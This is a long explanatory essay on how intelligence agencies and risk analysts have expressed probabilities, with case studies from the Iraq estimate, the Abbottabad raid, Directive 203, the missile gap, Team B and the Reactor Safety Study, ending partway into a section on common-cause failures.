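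After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It also found that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers and had misrepresented their own views by removing caveats from the public paper. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions.

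A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons. It blamed poor collection, poor analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning, more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. The briefs' headlines and repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

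The agencies therefore produced a wrong estimate and conveyed it badly. Better presentation would have weakened the nuclear case most, because the dissents concentrated there. It would have weakened the claim about chemical and biological weapons less, because no agency rejected it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017) suggests that if officials had made the speculative basis of the judgments clearer, they might have found it harder to justify regime change. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because the administration was already preparing for war before the agencies began writing the estimate, and few members of Congress seem to have read past the opening pages. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators had done so.

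### "Fifty-fifty", 2011

In the spring of 2011, US intelligence officials suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had traced a suspected courier to it, but the evidence also fitted a drug dealer or another wealthy recluse. This time the president heard the odds as numbers. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meeting in March, drawing on the journalist Mark Bowden's account. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound as high as 95%, and the agency's Michael Morell put it at 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, and some put it as low as 40% or even 30%.

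Barack Obama complained that such discussions offered "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty.

They think this was a poor reading of what he had heard, and they explain why with a lottery. Suppose a prize depends on drawing a red marble. One urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and the player cannot tell them apart. Each urn has a one-half chance of being the one chosen, so the chance of drawing red is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80%, or 60%. A player who acts as if it were 50% is treating the 40% urn as the likelier one, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equally likely. More generally, if advisers give probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the listener gives them weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that sum to 1, the combined probability is

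*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

With equal weights, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average to 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that some of these estimates deserved less weight than others. The lowest came from a "Red Team" told to argue against the evidence, so its members had deliberately slanted their figure downwards. The team leader who gave the highest may have been too attached to the case he or she had built. Without the Red Team's estimate the average is 78%, and without the highest and lowest estimates it is 70%. To arrive at 50%, Obama would have had to give the Red Team's 40% almost three-quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three.

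Averaging works only when the advisers have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises his to 40%. The 35% average would be too low, because an analyst who knew both facts would presumably go above 40%. This was probably a minor problem in the Abbottabad debate, since Morell, in Bowden's account, said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

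People often adjust a probability towards caution when the evidence is ambiguous. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this confuses how likely something is with how bad a mistake would be. A cautious person would lower the estimated chance that bin Laden was in the compound, to avoid a pointless raid, but would raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack, to avoid missing one. They want the president to consider the consequences of error when he chooses an action, without adjusting the probability.

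Obama may not have meant 50% literally. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama's later remarks show that he did not conclude the odds were 50%, and describes him as deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". But a week after the raid Obama told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation", a remark replayed in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). That sounds more like a probability, although he may have been speaking loosely.

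Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. If Obama was willing to act at 50%, a figure of 69% would have given him more reason to do so. But the confusion over the odds would have mattered to a president who wanted at least a 60% chance before sending troops into Pakistan.

Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to combine the estimates before they reach the president, because he has no training in the task and may hardly know the people advising him. In an interview broadcast by WUSF (2014), Friedman said he would have presented a weighted average of the advisers' views, with a separate statement of how confident they were. One risk is that a president who sees only "69%" does not learn that one adviser said 95% and another 40%, or why. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that their method also depends on someone's judgement of which advisers are credible.

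### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

After the Iraq failure, Congress passed a law in 2004 that called for common standards of analysis, and in 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties and distinguish evidence from assumptions. A revision in January 2015 gave the agencies a scale like the one Kent had wanted, with a numerical range for each phrase. Ho and colleagues set it beside the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time:

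| Phrase | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | below 10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | not used |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Realistic possibility | not used | 25–50% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | not used |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | above 90% |

The United States and Britain gave different probability ranges to every phrase they shared. An American analyst could call a 40% chance "unlikely", but a British colleague would have to call it a "realistic possibility".

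The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of the event, while confidence (low, moderate or high) reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. Van der Bles and colleagues draw a similar distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty. An analyst could have high confidence that a coup has only a 10% chance, or low confidence in an estimate of 80%. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers who see "high confidence" next to "likely" may merge them into one strong claim.

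Officials merge probability and confidence anyway. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence in 2011, described the Abbottabad probabilities as percentages "of confidence". Their later article, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), observes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence.

They would redefine it as how far an estimate might move if more information arrived. Suppose analysts put the chance that hostages are in a certain building at 65%. If a drone flight tomorrow could change that to 95% or 10%, the commander has good reason to wait. If no further evidence is likely to appear, the commander gains nothing by waiting and has to decide based on the 65% estimate. A label such as "moderate confidence" would not distinguish these situations, since the evidence available today could be equally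 good in both.

In the same month as the revision, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to portray likelihood. The agency's own system of words required analysts and readers to remember the meanings of 34 terms, according to Friedman and colleagues.

### Tests of words and numbers

A scale like Directive 203's helps only if readers understand "likely" as the writer meant it. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, using the scale in NATO's intelligence doctrine. That scale defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%.

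Participants first saw the scale, then read about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. They also read an analyst's forecast that it was likely (or unlikely) that half of the civilians would survive (or die). One group saw only the word, another saw the word with its range, and a third saw only the range. Everyone then gave a best guess of the probability the analyst had in mind.

Among the 902 people who had seen the full scale, about 40% of those who read only the word made a best guess inside the intended range, compared with 69% of those who read the numerical range, with or without the word. People who read only words gave almost the same median guess for "likely" as for "unlikely", close to 50% in both cases. In that group, 37% answered within a point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers.

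The forecast's wording may have led to some of those answers, because it concerned whether "half" of the civilians would survive, and for the words-only group "half" was the only proportion in the sentence. The participants were also members of the public answering online about a single scenario, so the failure rate could be lower among professional readers.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) avoided the first problem by using eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, and tested Directive 203's own scale on 924 people. Each participant gave a lowest and a highest probability, and the researchers measured how far that range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. Linking to the scale or showing the range in a pop-up box improved the overlap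 much less. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study of climate reports in which participants opened the linked scale only about one time in eight.

An organisation could instead redefine its terms to match what people already think they mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90%, but the American participants' answers suggested a range starting at 65% or 75%, depending on the method. When the researchers applied the new definitions to answers from Britain and Australia, the share of best guesses that fell in the right range rose from about a quarter to 40% or more. Most readers' guesses still fell outside the right range, and people who simply saw the numbers did better in both of the other experiments.

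When an analyst prints a range beside a word, as in "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word and is the same in every report. Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader may mistake it for an uncertainty interval specific to the event. They recommend dropping the words so that analysts can give a point estimate or a range that fits the case.

### Whether numbers give false precision

Many intelligence professionals think that a figure such as 65% makes a guess look like a measurement. Mark Lowenthal warns in a standard textbook that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser drew predictions from this worry and tested them on 407 national security officials at two US military education programmes. Most were officers of about the rank of colonel.

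If numbers make weak evidence look solid, officials who see them should be more willing to approve risky action and less willing to wait for more information. The researchers gave 208 officials three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half of the officials read the probabilities in words and half in percentages. They rated their support for acting and for waiting on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials considered only one version of the hostage rescue.

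The numbers did not make officials more willing to act. In the first group, the average difference in support was close to zero and not statistically significant. In the second group, support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while willingness to delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A parallel experiment with 1,458 members of the public also found less support for action when people saw numbers.

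The officials who saw numbers may have become more cautious because the numbers implied a higher risk than they would have inferred from the words. The researchers replaced each word with a figure near the middle of its official range, so an "unlikely" risk of hurting civilians in the hostage rescue became a 35% chance. But an earlier review, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the article, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. For officials who read the word that way, 35% would be about twice the risk. If this accounts for the result, the words had led officials to underestimate the risk that the analysts meant to convey, which is still a reason to prefer numbers.

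The worry about precision has more support when officials produce the estimates themselves. The researchers asked the 208 officials 35 questions, such as the chances that Russia's economy grew in 2014, and had them answer in percentages or on a scale of seven phrases. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who gives 90% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the statement is false, the score is 0.9², or 0.81, so the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

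The researchers converted numerical and verbal answers to the same seven levels so they could compare them. Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, or 6% to 8% worse when the researchers assumed different meanings for the phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a person who wants to leave a little doubt writes 90% or 95% when using numbers but picks "very likely" when using words, which covers probabilities as low as 80%.

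Most of the loss came from the weakest forecasters. Among officials who scored better than the median, the researchers found no significant difference between words and numbers. Not all participants were professional analysts, and an earlier study that the article cites found that real intelligence forecasts were underconfident on the whole. Training may help the weaker forecasters. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that 1,894 national security officials performed significantly better after two minutes of training.

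A range looks less exact than a single figure, and researchers disagree about whether that helps. Mandel and Irwin favour ranges because the width shows how uncertain the assessment is. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply in effect that someone who must act now, and has no reason to favour one end of a range, should treat "40% to 80%" exactly like "60%". The width matters if the decision-maker can wait for more evidence, but it shows only how uncertain the analysts are today. The decision-maker also needs to know whether a few more weeks of collection would narrow the range.

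## The missile gap and the Team B exercise

Between 1957 and 1961, American presidents and members of Congress received forecasts that greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have. These missiles could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and nothing could stop them in flight. Readers also mistook the largest force the Soviets could build for the force they probably would build, and compared that larger figure with the number of missiles the United States planned to have. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

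### The forecasts and the missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December the US intelligence agencies issued a special National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The table compares its best-known figure, and those of four later estimates, with the number of ICBMs the Soviets actually had on launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, gives the later forecasts and the true numbers.

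| Estimate | Forecast for | Agencies' figure | Air Force figure | Later found deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | could have 500 | no dissent | 4, rising to 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 (CIA director's choice) | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
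| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | expected faster growth | 4 |

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies' forecast of the Soviet ICBM force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In June 1961, their estimate of the existing force was still 12 to 25 times too high.

The Army and Navy estimates were more accurate. In August 1960 the two services expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles by mid-1963, and in June 1961 they thought the Soviets had only "a few". The Air Force estimates were the least accurate. In June 1961 it forecast 1,450 Soviet missiles for mid-1966, a total the Soviets did not reach until 1971, according to Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

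### From "could" to "will"

The figure of 500 began as an arbitrary assumption. The agencies wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile force, so they assumed 500 missiles at 50 launching facilities. They estimated that this force would require a peak output of about 40 missiles a month and some 28,000 crew members. The cost ranged from $2.2 billion for lightly protected sites above ground to $3.5 billion for hardened underground sites. The agencies concluded that the Soviets could afford any version, but wrote that they had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build this force.

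The conclusions at the front of the estimate gave a stronger impression. In the first, the agencies said they believed the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. In the fourth, they said the Soviets could probably have 500 missiles two, or at most three, years after their first ten. A reader combining these statements would conclude that the Soviets wanted 500 missiles, could have them by mid-1962 at the latest, and so probably would.

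The agencies also distributed the conclusions separately from the discussion. Readers who had only the conclusions could see that 500 was an arbitrary definition, but not that the agencies had no evidence of a plan to build that many.

Later summaries made the forecast firmer still. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a briefing note, dates the possible 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. A 1968 CIA paper omits the last year of that range. Garthoff writes that the agencies estimated 100 missiles deployed by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The agencies had said only that the Soviets could have that many, and had allowed up to a year longer for each figure.

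Politicians' wording also shifted from possibility to prediction. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". By October 1960 John F. Kennedy, the Democratic presidential candidate, was saying on television that "they are going to be ahead of us".

By then the administration had tried to correct the misunderstanding. In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had described what the Soviets could do in theory, while the new ones described what they would probably do. On that basis, he said, there was no missile gap. But the figures had fallen just when their definition changed, so critics could not tell how much of the fall came from new evidence. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, recalled in an interview for WGBH's television history *War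 and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, said officials had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget.

The agencies did have new evidence. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July, but by late August 1959 they had carried out only 15. The agencies concluded that the Soviets were not running a "crash" programme after all. They had also learned more about what a missile force needs besides missiles, including launchers, fuel and trained crews, and had begun to count launchers. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told senators in January 1960 that the revision did not rest only on a "new yardstick". Parkinson and Potter describe the senators as sceptical.

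In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, proposed in a footnote that the estimate give both the largest possible size of the current Soviet force and its probable size. If the agencies had done that from 1957 on, Gates would not have needed to explain a change of definition.

### Comparing a forecast with a plan

The missile gap was the difference between the projected Soviet and American missile forces. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1963 the Soviets would have 2,000 ICBMs and the United States 130. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, explain that the gap came from comparing the American force "as then programmed" with estimates of the future Soviet force. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls this a comparison of apples and oranges.

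The American number was a budget plan, which officials knew exactly and could raise the following year, while the Soviet number was a guess. Until 1960, it was a guess at how many missiles the Soviets could build. Anyone who subtracted one number from the other was treating the guess as if it were as certain as the plan, and assuming that the United States would leave its plan unchanged for years while the Soviets built as fast as they could.

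The ratio of Soviet to American missiles depended almost entirely on the guess at the size of the Soviet force. If McElroy's 3-to-1 ratio assumed 500 Soviet missiles, the American plan would have been about 167. With that plan unchanged, the February 1960 forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles lowers the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 to 1. The September 1961 figure of 10 to 25 gives the United States a lead of between 7 and 17 to 1.

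Counting only ICBMs also left out long-range bombers, in which the United States had a large lead. The agencies had earlier overestimated Soviet bomber numbers too. Between 1955 and 1957 they forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, which led to public alarm about a "bomber gap". The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted as tankers.

In 1968 Stoertz wrote a paper on the episode so that the CIA director could brief the incoming Nixon administration. It is preserved in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Stoertz conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but argued that they had contributed to the crisis without causing it. He said they had not compared the two countries' forces "as such" or published their estimates, but that both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration had used the estimates in public to support their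 own comparisons.

Stoertz was one of the estimators, so he had a reason to draw the line there. The agencies did not subtract American missiles from Soviet ones, but in August 1960 they did discuss when each forecast Soviet force could destroy American cities and most of the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers. Telling readers that the Soviets might soon be able to destroy the bombers on the ground gave them a strategic comparison, even without a count of American missiles.

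The division of labour between the CIA and the Defense Department also left decision-makers without a comparison of Soviet and American forces. Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a declassified letter to describe Dulles's briefing of Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that the Defense Department was the authority on that question. Kennedy therefore knew the official view of Soviet missiles during his campaign, contrary to the common claim that he was not told. But the CIA still expected a large Soviet force, so the briefing gave him little reason to drop his charge of a missile gap.

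### What the satellites changed

Until 1961 the agencies knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but very little about deployment. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose scale of odds the agencies had never adopted, drafted a note for the CIA director's briefings. He wrote that the analysts had fairly solid grounds for their description of the missile's range and performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. The note remained an unpublished draft and is now in the same CIA file.

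By then analysts had been arguing for a year about why nobody had found any missiles. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers to build, and there was no sign of them. The Army and Navy concluded that there was probably little to find, while the Air Force thought the United States was missing the evidence.

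A simple calculation shows why both views could seem reasonable. Suppose the Soviets have scattered 50 launching facilities at random, that photographs cover a share *c* of the territory, and that analysts recognise a share *d* of the facilities they photograph. The chance that they find none is

(1 − *cd*)^50

If the photographs cover a tenth of the territory and analysts recognise every launching facility in them, the chance of finding none when a large force exists is about 1 in 200, so an empty search is strong evidence against such a force. If analysts recognise only one facility in ten, the chance is about 60%, and an empty search is very weak evidence. Air Force officers held that a launching facility could look like anything, so they were in effect assuming that analysts would recognise very few facilities.

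The new evidence raised both *c* and *d*. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, but each flight covered only a narrow strip. In August 1960, a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird. By the following summer, photographs had revealed two ICBM complexes under construction or in use. Stoertz told WGBH that the key discovery was that launch sites in the field closely resembled the facilities at the test range. Analysts could then search a large area and trust the result when they found nothing.

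Other sources helped to explain why there were so few missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon because it was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Test flights in early 1961 showed that better missiles were on the way, and the Soviets had decided to wait for them. On 21 September 1961 the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, and said they expected no marked increase in the coming months.

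### Whether the estimates drove the spending

Some of the pressure for more missiles came before the December 1957 estimate. The Gaither Report, written by a commission that President Eisenhower had appointed, called for a much larger missile force that November. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Some of this would have happened whatever the agencies forecast, because officials could see Sputnik for themselves. Eisenhower had the same estimates as his critics but resisted their calls for much higher spending.

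The dispute led Eisenhower to resume U-2 flights over the Soviet Union after a sixteen-month halt, as political pressure for an answer grew. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Gary Powers, whose targets included suspected ICBM sites. Parkinson and Potter write that the missile gap controversy "led directly" to the loss, which ended U-2 flights over the country.

Kennedy took office in January 1961. The Arms Control Association traces his administration's retreat from the claim of a missile gap to a press briefing that February. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. He expanded the programme after his own officials had begun to doubt the gap, but six months before the agencies corrected their figures.

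The United States did not cut its planned missile force to match the corrected estimate. According to an account of uncertain origin on the website Weapons and Warfare, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned force was based on an exaggerated estimate, but a November meeting still set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. The United States had 1,054 by 1967. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965 before growing again.

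The United States did not shrink its planned force when forecasts of the Soviet force fell in September 1961. This suggests that the plan also depended on other things, including the momentum of programmes already under way, Air Force demands, Kennedy's campaign promises, and fear of what the Soviets might build later.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, gave the last of these as his reason. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was defending his record, but he conceded that he had bought more than the country needed. The uncertainty he described was about the late 1960s, and a correct count of launchers in 1961 would not have removed it.

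The overestimate may have made later forecasts come true. Kaysen worried that a large American missile force would encourage the Soviets to build more missiles. Garthoff criticizes the agencies more generally for treating Soviet plans as fixed and almost never considering that the Soviets might be responding to American decisions. Neither shows that the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s would have been smaller if the United States had built fewer missiles.

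### The case for guessing high

The estimators had several reasons to expect a large force. The Soviets had tested an ICBM and launched two satellites within three months, while American rockets were failing in public. Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and in 1957 no country had deployed an ICBM force for analysts to study. When the Soviet bomber fleet turned out to be small, analysts took this as a sign that the Soviets had spent the money on missiles instead.

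They also thought it safer to guess high. According to Garthoff, they reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat in a nuclear war, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. This can justify planning for more missiles than one expects. Suppose each missile by which the plan falls short does *k* times as much harm as each missile by which it overshoots. To minimize expected harm, planners should prepare for a number of missiles that has a *k*/(*k* + 1) probability of being at least as large as the true number. If *k* is 9, they should prepare for a number that the Soviets have only a 10% chance of exceeding.

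But this figure is for planning, and it can be far above the most likely number. Friedman and Zeckhauser draw the same distinction in their advice to presidents. If analysts raise their estimate to be safe without saying so, a president who makes his own allowance for the danger will count it twice. Garthoff thinks policymakers should decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the worst one, but nobody ever asked them directly.

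The evidence did not require high estimates. Between October 1954 and March 1957, the American agencies expected the first Soviet ICBM units in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the tests and Sputnik, they made the expected date two years earlier, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction".

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee estimated Soviet ICBM numbers more accurately than American analysts did, using very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence. The two countries' analysts differed mainly in what they assumed about Soviet intentions and priorities. But British estimates of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Britain were poor for most of the period, so the committee's success with ICBMs may owe more to a lucky assumption than to a better method.

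The Army and Navy had the same intelligence as the Air Force but came closer to the truth. Each service stood to gain from its estimate, since a large Soviet force strengthened the case for spending on Air Force missiles and a small one left more money for the other services. Stoertz, who knew many of the officers, believed most of them were sincere. An Air Force officer who had spent his career on long-range nuclear forces naturally expected a rival power to want them too. Either way, Eisenhower could not tell how much of each figure came from evidence and how much from the service's outlook.

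### Team B, 1976

The argument about Soviet aims continued after the missile gap closed. In 1960 the Air Force insisted the Soviets sought decisive superiority, while the other agencies thought they mainly wanted to deter an attack. Garthoff notes that the Air Force's dissent "continued to simmer" in footnotes until the challenge from Team B.

In the later 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake, repeatedly forecasting fewer ICBMs than the Soviets went on to deploy. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a widely read critique of their record. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, rejected the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976.

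Three groups of outsiders received the same secret intelligence as the government's analysts, who became Team A. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied low-altitude air defence, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third group, which was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither Report.

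The organisers deliberately chose Team B members who considered the Soviet threat more serious than the agencies did, as the team acknowledged in its report. They did not set up a matching group of people who thought the agencies overestimated the threat. The exercise could therefore reveal arguments for a higher estimate but was unlikely to produce any for a lower one.

In December 1976 Team B concluded that the Soviets wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders wrote and believed. It also accused them of "mirror-imaging", which meant assuming that the Soviets thought about deterrence as Americans did.

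Team B's second charge had some merit. Garthoff also finds mirror-imaging in the estimates, though not the kind that worried Team B. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they underrated the forces the Soviets built to strike Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the total reached 709. Garthoff also confirms that Soviet plans called for an all-out offensive in Europe if war came. This supports only part of Team B's conclusion, because an army can plan to win a war without intending to start one.

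Team B's specific forecasts were less accurate. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 article *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*. Team B and the CIA had also disagreed about whether the Backfire was meant to attack the United States. The CIA thought the Soviets would use it mainly in regions close to the Soviet Union, and Garthoff writes that they did. In 1983 CIA analysts concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, when Team B warned of a drive for superiority.

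In one of its arguments, Team B repeated the Air Force's reasoning from 1960. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without listening for them. It found this hard to understand given how much research the Soviets had done, and suggested that they might already have deployed such a system without the United States noticing. Both Team B and the Air Force treated a lack of sightings as a sign of concealment, so no search could count against their conclusions.

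The group that studied missile accuracy had a narrower question, which technical evidence could help answer. Its members were outsiders with strong technical knowledge, and they believed Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies had thought. The agencies moved towards that view, but this apparently made their estimate worse. In 1985 newspapers reported that the CIA had since decided that the SS-19, one of the main missiles, was considerably less accurate than it had estimated.

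The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in 1978. It accepted that competing analysis could be useful, but found that choosing Team B's members from one end of the range of opinion had reduced the exercise's value. Leaks to newspapers had also turned a secret check on the estimates into a public argument during the presidential transition.

A fairer Team B exercise would have included critics on both sides and required each team to say in advance what evidence would prove it wrong. Even then, a president would not have known which team to believe. Eisenhower had faced the same problem in August 1960, when the agencies gave him three competing forecasts, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles, with 36 dissenting footnotes. All three forecasts were too high, and the agencies kept arguing until satellites provided evidence they had all lacked.

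## The Reactor Safety Study and its executive summary

In the early 1970s, nobody could determine by observation how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt, because none had melted in any American commercial reactor of the types then in use. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to calculate the probability of a core melt from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

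His team finished in October 1975. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, so the NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. Policy makers and the public mostly read the 12-page executive summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, but it kept the method.

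### Why the AEC wanted a probability

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. An unpublished update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown larger. Neither study gave a credible probability of such an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate this probability in the 1960s. The first gave one major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation, and the second gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year.

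Wellock, the NRC's historian, shows that AEC officials wanted Rasmussen's study for different purposes. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, hoped it would help regulators find weak points in reactors. James Ramey, a commissioner, saw a chance for good publicity and added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aircraft and lifts. That section became the executive summary. Ramey left the AEC in mid-1973, when the team had done little of its main calculation, so officials had planned the comparison before they had a reliable number for it.

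The Reactor Safety Study was expected to produce a reassuring estimate of the chance of a meltdown. People in the industry had long assumed that the chance was one in a million per reactor per year, and the first rough estimate by Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, agreed. The draft of August 1974 put it at 1 in 17,000, almost 60 times higher, and the final version put it at 1 in 20,000.

### From broken parts to a melted core

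Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram that the Defense Department and NASA had developed. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If several parts must all fail to disable the system, analysts multiply their probabilities of failure. If any one failure would disable it, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

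In a hypothetical plant, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if both pumps fail to start or if a valve on their shared water supply sticks. Each pump fails once in 100 demands and the valve once in 10,000.

- Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000
- Emergency cooling fails: 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 1 in 5,000
- The core melts: 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 5 million per year

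The method appealed to the AEC because calculating the result doesn't require a past meltdown at this plant. The real study followed thousands of such paths, then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data.

### When one cause disables several parts

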